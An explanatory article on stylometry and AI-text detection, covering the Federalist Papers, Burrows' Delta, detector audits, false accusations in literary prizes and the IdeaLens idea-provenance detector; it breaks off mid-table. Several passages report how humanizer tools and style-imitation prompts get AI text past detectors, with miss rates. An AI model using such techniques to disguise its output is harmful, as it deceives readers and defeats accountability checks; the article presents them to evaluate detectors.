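# Identifying which AI model wrote a text, and whether its reasoning is its own, from writing style

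## How writing style can identify an author

Stylometry is the measurement of writing habits, such as word frequencies and punctuation, as evidence of authorship. Scholars have applied it to anonymous political essays, Julius Caesar's war commentaries and a detective novel that J.K. Rowling published under another name. Researchers have recently applied the same measurements to text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

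People try to identify the source of a text for two practical reasons, accountability and oversight. For accountability, a reader, a customer or a court may need to know whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and whose machine it was. For oversight, reviewers need to know whether a model's reasoning is its own. Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of misbehaviour. The trace is of little use for this if it came from another model, an editor or a summariser. The tools for both purposes are older than language models, and the most influential go back to a study of eighteenth-century newspaper essays.

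### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, New York newspapers published 77 anonymous essays urging the state to ratify the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote them, but Hamilton and Madison left conflicting accounts of who wrote 12 of them, and historians argued over those for more than a century. Mosteller and Wallace (1963) applied statistics to the dispute in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*. Average sentence length, an obvious measure, did not help distinguish the two men, because Hamilton's was 34.55 words and Madison's was 34.59.

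So they counted words, but first they had to choose which ones. The rate of "war" varies widely within each man's work, because it is high in an essay on the armed forces and low in one on voting. It therefore reveals very little about the writer. Function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions and the like) are more useful because a writer needs "by", "to" and "of" whatever the subject is. The best single word for telling the two men apart was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

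Mosteller and Wallace compared the two sorts of word in a preliminary analysis. They chose and weighted words using half of the essays of known authorship, then tested the same words on the other half. For each group of words, they measured the gap between the two authors' average scores in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The gap for "upon" rose from 3.3 in the first half to 3.8 in the second. It fell from 3.5 to 2.5 for other function words, from 2.7 to 0.9 for more meaningful words that had looked safe, and from 1.3 to 0.3 for words suspected of following the topic. Most of the apparent power of the meaningful words had come from the particular essays used to choose them.

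Function words may also be harder to forge. Kestemont, Stover and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating the writings of Julius Caesar*, point out that imitators copy rare and striking words, whereas psycholinguistic research suggests that writers pay little conscious attention to grammatical words. However, Mosteller and Wallace found some function words, namely pronouns and auxiliary verbs, "dangerously contextual", and many later analysts drop pronouns altogether.

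The main study turned counts into odds. Take "also", with the simplified rates that Mosteller and Wallace use to explain the method: 0.25 per thousand words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. In a 2,000-word essay one then expects 0.5 uses from Hamilton and 1 from Madison. Suppose the essay has four. The Poisson formula, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability of a count x when the expected count is λ:

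P(x) = e^(−λ) · λ^x / x!

The probability of four uses is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, which favors Madison by about 10 to 1. If the words are independent, the ratios for different words multiply, so a few dozen words that are each weak evidence can together give strong evidence. Mosteller and Wallace cut 165 candidate words to 30 and estimated each man's rates of use from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison.

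They checked the method on 98 papers of known authorship, and the more cautious of their two probability models favored the correct author for all 98. The method attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. The odds for Madison were lowest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after corrections, and next lowest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. To their surprise, the group of words that contributed most was a dull one: "to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also".

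The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the size of the odds. Switching from the cautious model, which lets a writer's rate of using a word vary from essay to essay, to the Poisson model multiplied the odds for one Hamilton paper by about 22,000. Mosteller and Wallace thought even thousands to one "may be still a bit extreme" after allowing for events outside the model, such as editing. When they presented the work in 1962, TIME magazine asked whether Hamilton had written the essays and Madison had just crossed out every "upon". Mosteller and Wallace considered this unlikely, because Madison would have had to revise enormously to match his own rates for so many words. But changing even one word can affect the odds considerably. An "upon" in the newspaper text of No. 58 is missing from the later book edition, and restoring it cuts the odds for Madison from roughly 66 million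 to 1 to 4 million to 1.

### Burrows' Delta

The Federalist calculation was laborious and designed to distinguish between two authors. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a much simpler measure, Delta, which is still a standard starting point. Delta relies on very frequent words and adds up many weak differences, two main ideas that *The Exact Analysis of Text* (Nerbonne, 2007) traces to Mosteller and Wallace.

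The analyst first picks the most frequent words in a collection of texts by many writers, and works out each word's average rate in that collection and its standard deviation. Each rate in a text then becomes a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the rate lies above or below the average:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

Delta is the average absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores across all the chosen words. A low Delta means the texts use those words at similar rates, and the analyst attributes the text to the candidate with the lowest Delta.

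Here is a calculation by hand, with one questioned text, two candidate authors (Ann and Ben), and three words. The numbers are invented. Rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Questioned text | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 64 (+0.50) | 54 (−0.75) | 66 (+0.75) |
| and | 28 | 4 | 24 (−1.00) | 26 (−0.50) | 30 (+0.50) |
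| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 (+1.50) | 6 (+1.00) | 4.5 (−0.50) |

The questioned text's z-scores differ from Ann's by 1.25, 0.50 and 0.50, so her Delta is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. They differ from Ben's by 0.25, 1.50 and 2.00, so his Delta is 3.75 / 3 = 1.25. Ann is the more likely author because her Delta is lower.

The z-scores decide the matter here. If one simply adds up the differences in raw rates, Ann is 12.5 away and Ben only 10, because "the" is so common that it drowns the other two words. Dividing by the standard deviation gives "but" its say. Stein and Argamon (2006), in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, show that the average rate cancels out when one z-score is subtracted from another, so only the standard deviation affects the result. (For "the", Ann's difference is just 10 / 8 = 1.25.)

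Real analyses use more words, commonly between 50 and 500 according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). For example, in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, Suddaby and Ross (2026) tested the fringe theory that Percy Bysshe Shelley wrote his wife's novel. With 200 frequent words, the distance from *Frankenstein* was 0.642 to Mary Shelley's other novels, 0.840 to the novels of her father, William Godwin, and 0.938 to Percy Shelley's prose. They then took each book of known authorship out of the collection in turn and treated it as anonymous. Delta identified the right author 96% of the time.

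In that study, Percy Shelley's essays and poems looked so unlike his novels that Suddaby and Ross left out the essays and gave the poems a separate profile. A writer's habits shift with the kind of text, so Stein and Argamon advise using Delta only on documents of one well-defined type. A rival method, the support vector machine, learns a boundary between authors from labelled examples. It was only 79% accurate on the same books, and several of its errors assigned other people's work to Mary Shelley. Suddaby and Ross suspect that this happened because she had six novels in the collection, more than most of the other authors.

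Researchers have since proposed many variants of Delta. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, tested two new variants on novels and other literary texts in four languages and found that one consistently matched or beat the original.

### Attribution, verification and the impostors method

One candidate always has the lowest Delta. If Ann were removed from the example above, Ben would become the nearest author, at 1.25, even though his writing hasn't changed. Whether that is a problem depends on what the analyst already knows.

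Attribution means choosing a text's author from several candidates, or naming one without a list of candidates. In a closed set, the true author is known to be among the candidates, as with Hamilton and Madison. In an open set, the author may be somebody else, so a sound method must be able to return "none of these". Verification means deciding whether one named author wrote a text. Kestemont and colleagues compare the closed set to a police line-up. They consider verification harder but also more realistic, because outside the laboratory people usually can't guarantee that the true author is among the candidates. Most questions about language models are open-set, because new models and new versions appear all the time.

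In verification, it is hard to know how close two texts must be to conclude that the same person wrote both. A Delta of 0.75 means little by itself. *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (Koppel and Winter, 2014) addresses this by using other writers, called impostors, for comparison.

1. Collect texts that the suspect certainly wrote, and a pool of similar texts by people who certainly did not write the questioned one.
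2. Pick at random half of the features (the frequent words, say) and half of the impostor texts.
3. Using only those features, check whether the questioned text is closer to one of the suspect's texts than to every impostor text in the draw.
4. Repeat with fresh random draws, typically 100 times.
5. The score is the share of rounds that the suspect won. Above an upper threshold the answer is yes, below a lower one it is no, and in between the analyst declines to answer.

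Drawing the features at random matters because two writers can resemble each other by accident on a few words. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) argues that only the real author should be similar enough to keep being the closest match as the features change from round to round.

Using whole words, Suddaby and Ross got scores for *Frankenstein* of 1 for Mary Shelley, 0.05 for Godwin and 0 for Percy Shelley. Their thresholds, tuned on the other books, were 0.20 and 0.78. *Authorship verification with the package stylo* (Eder, 2018), a tutorial for the Computational Stylistics Group's free software, tests Rowling's pseudonymous novel *The Cuckoo's Calling*. Rowling scores 1, C.S. Lewis and J.R.R. Tolkien score 0, and the thriller writer Harlan Coben scores 0.34. The score is the share of rounds a candidate wins against a particular set of rivals, so 0.34 doesn't mean that Coben wrote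 a third of the book or that there is a one-in-three chance he wrote it.

The method therefore depends on well-chosen impostors. If the suspect is the only crime novelist in the pool, any crime novel may look like the suspect's work. *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017) lists several practical problems: suitable texts in the right genre may not exist, an impostor text may turn out to be by the true author, and the repeated rounds take a lot of computing. Results also vary widely. Kestemont and colleagues ran the method on test sets from PAN, an annual competition in text forensics, using a combined score on which random guessing would get about 25 out of 100. Their best setting scored 93.7 on Dutch essays but only 35.1 on English ones, where the best competitor had scored 51.3. They suspected that the impostors were the problem, since they came from the same small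 set of essays and may have been too close in content to the questioned texts. For a suspected language model, the natural impostors are other models' answers to similar prompts.

### Why a language model has a style

A language model's writing habits come from the way it generates text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. If the probabilities consistently favor certain tokens, those tokens will appear unusually often over a few thousand words, much as "upon" did in Hamilton's writing.

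A model first learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, so its early habits reflect what its developer collected, filtered and repeated. Developers then tune the model on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. If the raters like short lists, warm openings or frequent hedges, the model will tend to produce them on every subject, which makes these habits more like function words than topic words for identifying the model.

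Other influences on a model's style act after training. A system prompt, the instructions that a service's operator places ahead of the user's message, can change tone, length and layout while the model stays the same. Sampling settings control how the software picks from the model's probabilities. The best-known is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if a model gives "however" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31, so "however" turns up more often. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens, including many rare words.

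It is fairly clear that tools made for human authors can measure such habits. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, analysed Russian texts with a version of Delta that counts trigrams (sequences of three items). The method grouped the output of related model families together without training on labelled examples.

Still, the "author" in such a test is a model together with its prompt and sampling settings, and a profile built from one combination may fit another badly. The argument about unconscious habit also does not carry over to models. People cannot easily control how often they use "of" and "by", but nobody has shown that a model's rates for these words stay the same when its instructions change, so this has to be tested by experiment.

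A model's style fingerprint is the pattern of habits that distinguishes its text from other models' text. Nobody puts it there on purpose, whereas a watermark is a signal that the developer adds during generation and later detects with a key. In one well-known design, the software uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two lists at each step, then makes tokens from one list slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count whether the text has more tokens from the favoured lists than chance would produce.

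A watermark's key makes its error rate much easier to calculate in advance, while a fingerprint's error rate has to be measured on texts of known origin. But a watermark requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya note that nobody can add one to another company's output afterwards. Without that cooperation, style may be the only evidence in the text itself.

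### How to read an error rate

Trials of these methods measure success in several ways, and the same result can look good or bad depending on the measure. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and it has to be compared with the accuracy of guessing. If there are ten equally common candidates, guessing is right 10% of the time, so 50% accuracy is a good result, but if there are only two, 50% is no better than guessing.

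Accuracy is also misleading when one class is much bigger than another. If a test set has 950 texts by people and 50 by AI, a program that labels everything "human" is 95% accurate but detects none of the AI texts. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each class. Here the program gets 100% of the human texts and 0% of the AI texts right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

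When a verdict could harm someone, the most important measure is the false positive rate, the share of texts by others that a test attributes to the suspected author (or AI). Most methods give each text a score, and the analyst chooses the threshold above which to attribute a text to the suspect. Suppose that 1,000 texts are by the suspect and 1,000 are by others, and that the analyst sets the threshold so that only 10 of the others' texts score above it. The false positive rate is then 1%. If 620 of the suspect's texts score above the threshold, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is 62%. A lower threshold might identify 900 of the suspect's texts but also misattribute 150 of the others'.

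Stein and Argamon plot this trade-off as a curve over all thresholds. The area under it is 50% for guesswork and 100% for a perfect test. This area is useful for comparing methods, but it includes thresholds too loose to base an accusation on, so a detection rate at a stated, low false positive rate is usually more informative. For open sets, they also distinguish between naming the wrong candidate when the true author is on the list and naming any candidate when the true author is not. A trial that uses only closed sets cannot reveal the second error. The chance that a particular accusation is wrong also depends on how common the suspect's texts are among those tested, so it can't be calculated from the false positive rate alone.

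## Deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text

In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused one of them, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". Granta showed the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. In a statement, the magazine's publisher, Rausing (2026), quoted Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also pointed to a few passages with odd, specific details that models rarely produce unprompted. Rausing added that "perhaps we never will know".

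Someone also ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged stories by Nazir and two other writers as at least partly AI-written, according to *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026). The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, then examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines. It concluded that none of the winning stories involved AI and named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

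The second dispute ended differently. On August 24, the Wall Street Journal printed an op-ed in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Pangram labelled it 100% AI-generated. *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Peck, 2026) and *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI* (Welch, 2026) both reported that Druckenmiller confirmed he had used AI. The newspaper had not told its readers. Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, said the op-ed broke no rules because what counts is whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument". *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) quotes parts of his statement.

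The same detector flagged both texts. One author confirmed the finding, but an inquiry rejected it for the other text. The weight a flag deserves depends on how the detector works and how often it is wrong.

### How trained detectors work

The simplest detectors use the measurements of the Federalist study to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) took human-written summaries from Wikipedia and asked several language models to write about the same terms. They cut each text to ten sentences and counted features of vocabulary, grammar, sentence structure and punctuation.

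A decision tree then sorts the texts by a series of yes-or-no tests on those counts. In an invented example, the tree checks whether a text has more than six commas per hundred words and, if so, whether it uses "additionally" more than once. The training program picks the tests and cut-off points that best separate the labelled examples. One tree is crude, so Przystalski and colleagues also used LightGBM, a program that builds many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It adds up the outputs of all the trees to classify the text.

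The method told Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 98% accuracy on equal numbers of each. Accuracy across all the two-way comparisons ranged from 79% to 100%. An analyst can also calculate how much each feature contributed to each of the trees' decisions. The models used more uniform grammar than people did and overused certain words. However, some of the useful features were typical of encyclopaedia writing in general, so the classifier had partly learned what a Wikipedia entry looks like. Przystalski and colleagues limit their claim to "a well-defined text type", and the models they tested are now old.

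Pangram and similar products use a neural network that learns which features to use, so nobody has to specify features such as the number of commas. The network is a transformer, the same kind that underlies language models, but it outputs a judgment of whether a person or an AI wrote the text instead of the next word. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's judgments match the labels on its training texts, so it can detect combinations of habits that no analyst would think to list. However, its judgments are hard to explain to people whose writing it labels as AI-generated.

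A detector like this must be trained on unusual human writing, or it will mistake such writing for AI text. *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) describes the company's solution, called hard negative mining. After a first round of training, the company runs the detector on many human texts and collects the ones it wrongly flags. A language model then writes a "mirror" of each, similar in subject and length, and the company adds both texts to the training set and trains the detector again. Later versions also judge a document in pieces. Pangram 3.1 needs at least 75 words and splits the text into windows with a result for each, which allows a verdict of "mixed" (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*).

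The detector GPTZero relies on how predictable each word is to a language model and how much that predictability varies through the text. AI text tends to be predictable because language models mostly generate probable words. But text by people who write plainly, or in a second language with a limited vocabulary, can be predictable too.

### Audits of detectors

Companies that sell detectors publish their own error rates, usually measured on private data. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) independently tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one based on the RoBERTa network. The test used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every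 passage, following its content and structure without copying its wording. Because the counterparts matched the originals in subject and length, a detector could not succeed just by telling topics apart.

The first measure was the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a random AI passage scores higher than a random human one. Pangram's area was at least 99.79% for every genre and model. The lowest figures for OriginalityAI and GPTZero were 98.41% and 96.00%, both on restaurant reviews. The open-source detector's area ranged from 40% to 78%. On news articles it was below 50% for all four models, so the detector tended to give human articles higher AI scores than AI articles. Its makers had trained it on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

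To calculate error rates, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector that gave the biggest gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. Pangram made essentially no errors of either kind on medium and long passages, and its miss rate did not exceed 2% for any of the four models, according to The Decoder. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from the University of Chicago, where both men work. These error rates are a little too low for all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. Mosteller and Wallace avoided this problem by testing their chosen words on fresh essays.

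All three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, as Chicago Booth notes, and Jabarian and Imas consider only Pangram usable at that length. They also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. Pangram still caught most of the rewritten texts, but the other two detectors were vulnerable.

They propose that schools and employers use a policy cap. The institution sets the highest false positive rate it will accept, say 0.5%, raises each detector's threshold until its false positives fall to that level, and then compares how much AI text each one still catches. This is fairer than comparing the detectors' raw scores, which are on different scales. Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap without losing accuracy. However, a small sample can't measure false positive rates precisely enough to check a cap this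 low. A 0.5% cap allows nine mistakes in 1,992 human passages, but a single mistake among the 100 restaurant reviews is a rate of 1%.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a newer audit of the June 2026 versions of the detectors. It used 495 passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three newer models wrote passages for comparison. They wrote half from a basic request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For the other half, the models were given five samples of an author's work and told to imitate the style.

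| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed, basic request | AI texts missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. Imitation worked best in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25% of the AI passages overall and 48% of those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. People therefore have a fair chance of avoiding detection with only a few writing samples and a prompt.

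No false positives in 495 passages is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Larger samples give a tighter limit. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4, released in July 2026, on 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common. It flagged two, or 0.01%. The company's own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 0.0041%, about one in 24,000. The two estimates agree within the margin of error. The detector is less sensitive in languages other than English, where it caught only 71% of AI texts in the web study.

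All these trials compare pure human text with pure AI text. Many real documents fall in between, and the error rates on them are very different. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model improved the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For the improved abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

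Whether those flags are errors depends on which rule applies. A model did rewrite the sentences, and the instruction went well beyond correcting grammar by asking for prose that sounded more human. But the findings were the researchers' own, and many universities and journals allow such help.

Karr and colleagues also put the AI texts through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, after which Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. This seems to conflict with the StealthGPT result and with Pangram's claim, reported by The Decoder, that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers. However, the tests used different humanizers and different versions of the detector. Companies keep updating both kinds of product, so each result applies only to the versions tested. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense.

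### From an error rate to an accusation

Someone weighing an accusation needs to know the chance that a person wrote the text, given that the detector flagged it. Calculating that from the false positive rate also requires the base rate, which is the share of tested texts that an AI wrote.

Suppose a school tests 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, with a detector that catches 97% of AI texts. That is close to the 96.7% that *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measured for Pangram 4.1, in a study that mainly tests general-purpose models on the same task. The detector correctly flags 97 essays. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays. The school makes 106 accusations, and 97 / 106, or about 92%, are right. In general:

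share of accusations that are right = (AI texts × detection rate) / (AI texts × detection rate + human texts × false positive rate)

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the expected number of wrongly flagged essays is 0.09, and 99.9% of accusations are right. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the difference between the two detectors is much larger.

| AI essays among 1,000 | Accusations that are right at a 1% false positive rate | At 0.01% |
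|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 49% | 99.0% |

With the worse detector and few cheats, half of the accused are innocent. The detection rate affects this share much less. If the detector caught only half of the AI essays in the first example, 85% of the accusations would still be right.

The calculation can also use odds, as Mosteller and Wallace did. A flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the text by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. This ratio is 97 when the false positive rate is 1% and 9,700 when it is 0.01%. The starting odds were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, so with a 1% false positive rate, a flag raises them to 97 to 9, or about 11 to 1, which is the same 92% probability.

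A flag from the best current detector is therefore strong evidence at face value, but several things weaken it as evidence against a particular person.

A detector's error rate is an average over many kinds of writing, and it may be higher for kinds that were rare in its training data. Errors can also cluster in one person's work. If a writer's habits resemble a model's, the detector will probably flag a second essay as well as the first, so the second flag adds less evidence than the first did.

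The number of texts tested matters too. If people wrote all 7,806 entries for the Commonwealth prize, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would still flag about 78 of them. At 0.01%, it would flag about one. Someone who tests thousands of texts and publishes only the flagged ones will eventually accuse an innocent writer, even with a very good detector.

AI-edited text is the most common difficulty. Suppose another 100 of the school's 1,000 essays are by students who wrote their own drafts and had AI improve the prose, and the detector flags 64% of those, as Pangram did with the early abstracts. It then flags 64 edited essays in addition to the 97 it flags correctly. The accusation "AI wrote this" is right only about 60% of the time, even if the detector makes almost no errors on essays written without AI.

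A school can wrongly flag more essays if it treats the label "mixed" as evidence of AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a positive. When "mixed" counted too, Pangram's rate was much higher, and GPTZero's rose tenfold when its less confident verdicts were also included.

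A flag is therefore a good reason to ask how somebody wrote a text, but not to punish them without asking. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work. This evidence is about the particular text, whereas an error rate describes a large group of texts.

### Who faces false accusations

The Commonwealth dispute was one of several in 2026. In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", and days later The Atlantic reported that Pangram flagged almost the entire story. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, analysed the metadata of the drafts, and let the award stand. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) adds that they found Kundizeza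 had worked on the story for 27 hours. In France, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an investigation, although Orélien denied using AI.

The Atlantic defended its report by saying that Pangram had rated the Caine Prize's 25 previous winners as 100% human. This is evidence that the detector doesn't flag African fiction indiscriminately. But 25 stories are too few to show that errors are rare, since a detector that wrongly flagged one such story in ten would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of them. The organisers also had the drafts, which are direct evidence about the story in question.

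All the accused writers in these prize disputes were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls this racism. Kejera argues that detectors are biased against "non-standard" English. The best-known evidence is a 2023 Stanford study, which found that many detectors consistently mistook non-native writers' English for AI text. NPR points out that the study predates Pangram, and that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native writing. The Stanford finding is therefore a good reason to distrust detectors from that time and others like them, but we can't assume it applies to every detector sold today.

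Bias can also come from the choice of which texts to test. If critics check only the winners of African and Caribbean prizes, every false positive will fall on African and Caribbean writers, even if the detector treats everyone alike. None of the audits above measures this bias, because they used texts selected by a rule, while people in the disputes chose which texts to test.

Among academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and only 2% in chemistry. Texts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher scores. Still, it seems likelier that some of the recent authors used AI than that the detector penalises a scholarly style, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians presumably wrote in much the same way. Karr and colleagues rightly don't treat the recent flags as either errors or proof.

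Whether a writer is falsely accused of using AI can depend on which detector is used. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that the Authors Guild, the main US organisation for published writers, tried several detectors on human-written texts. Some got every text right and others got every one wrong. The Guild warns that an author can lose a contract over a false result, and wants publishers to disclose their methods and let authors defend themselves.

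### Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

Gigot defended the Druckenmiller op-ed without disputing the detector's finding, arguing that who wrote the words was the wrong question as long as the argument was the author's own. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prose provenance (who wrote the words) from idea provenance (who decided what to say, including the claims, the events and their order), and introduces a detector for idea provenance.

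Nobody has a large collection of texts with labels for who had the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues got round this by keeping the labels of an ordinary detector and changing what the new one sees:

1. They took a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled as either human or AI, and left out the mixed ones. They assumed that in these documents the words and the ideas came from the same source.
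2. A language model reduced each document to an outline. Each item gives a passage's role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content.
3. Another model paraphrased the outlines, to remove any wording that had survived from the original.
4. They trained IdeaLens to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline alone.

IdeaLens discards the style and keeps the content, the reverse of Mosteller and Wallace's Federalist method, which discarded words that varied with the topic. As a control, Rajendhran and colleagues trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels. Any difference between the two detectors must therefore come from using outlines instead of the full text.

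One experiment varied the amount of human planning in texts written entirely by AI. The researchers started with 500 web documents, some written by humans and some by AI, and made six prompts from each. The least detailed prompt gave only the topic, while the most detailed gave a complete outline and an instruction to add nothing. Models then wrote new documents from these prompts. When the original was human, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents written from the least detailed prompt but only 6.8% of those written from the most detailed. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% of the documents written from the most detailed prompt, which was correct by its own standard because AI had written the prose. When the original was AI-written, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% of documents at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone do not explain the drop for human originals.

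In the opposite experiment, people wrote stories from AI ideas. Seventeen computer science students and staff wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without having read the originals. They worked in person to prevent cheating. IdeaLens flagged 68% of their stories, Pangram 8% and ProseLens none. With only 50 stories, the true figure for IdeaLens could be anywhere from 54% to 79%. Most of the stories it missed had fantastic or speculative elements, and the writers had generally added events or details, so some of the misses may reflect human ideas.

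IdeaLens also flags far fewer human texts that a model has only edited. In one set of student essays with minor corrections by a model, it flagged 0.5%, while Pangram 4 flagged 54.6%. On tests with purely human and purely AI documents, it caught 91.1% of the AI ones at a false positive rate of 0.6%. It doesn't use the wording, so human and AI texts evidently differ in content too. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, AI texts tend to contain details that would fit any similar subject and claims that go beyond the evidence, and to leave out drawbacks. For example, a human review of a camera mentioned a hatch that the user cannot open while the camera is on a tripod, whereas an AI review of a speaker praised its "premium audio fidelity".

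IdeaLens has weaknesses that matter when it is used to accuse someone. It was trained on Pangram's labels, some of which would be wrong if many people had given their own ideas to a model to write up. It can only label ideas "human" or "AI", even when they came from both. Its false positive rate of 0.6% is about 60 times the rate that the web study found for Pangram 4, although the two rates were measured on different texts.

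Rajendhran and colleagues ran IdeaLens on Druckenmiller's op-ed. The op-ed scored 98.3%, above the threshold of 86.3%, so IdeaLens attributed its ideas to AI as well. They stress that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked. In their experiment, IdeaLens was about 14 times as likely to flag a text when the prompt gave only a topic as when it gave a full human outline. But the flag rate fell most sharply when the prompts began to include the content of the outline, so a writer who supplied a thesis and a rough structure but left the supporting points to the model might well be flagged too.

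Gigot also said that "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion", which is yet another standard. A person can sincerely hold an opinion, and answer for it in public, after a model has supplied both the arguments and the words. Neither kind of detector can test whether a person sincerely holds an opinion.

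## Telling one model from another with trained classifiers

Detectors like Pangram separate AI text from human text, but accountability can also depend on which AI wrote the text. An investigator who finds a security hole in machine-written software may want to know which model wrote the code, to look for the same flaw elsewhere. The task is like deciding whether Hamilton or Madison wrote a disputed Federalist paper, except that the candidate authors are models. Researchers train a classifier on some texts of known origin and test it on the rest.

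### Five chat models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They built their classifier on LLM2vec, a language model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They added a final layer that converts the embedding into one score per candidate model, then trained the classifier to give the true source the highest score. The classifier used only the first 512 tokens of each answer and identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

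All five models are now old, so the more lasting question is what information in their answers distinguished them. To find out, Sun and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the answers and repeated the test.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
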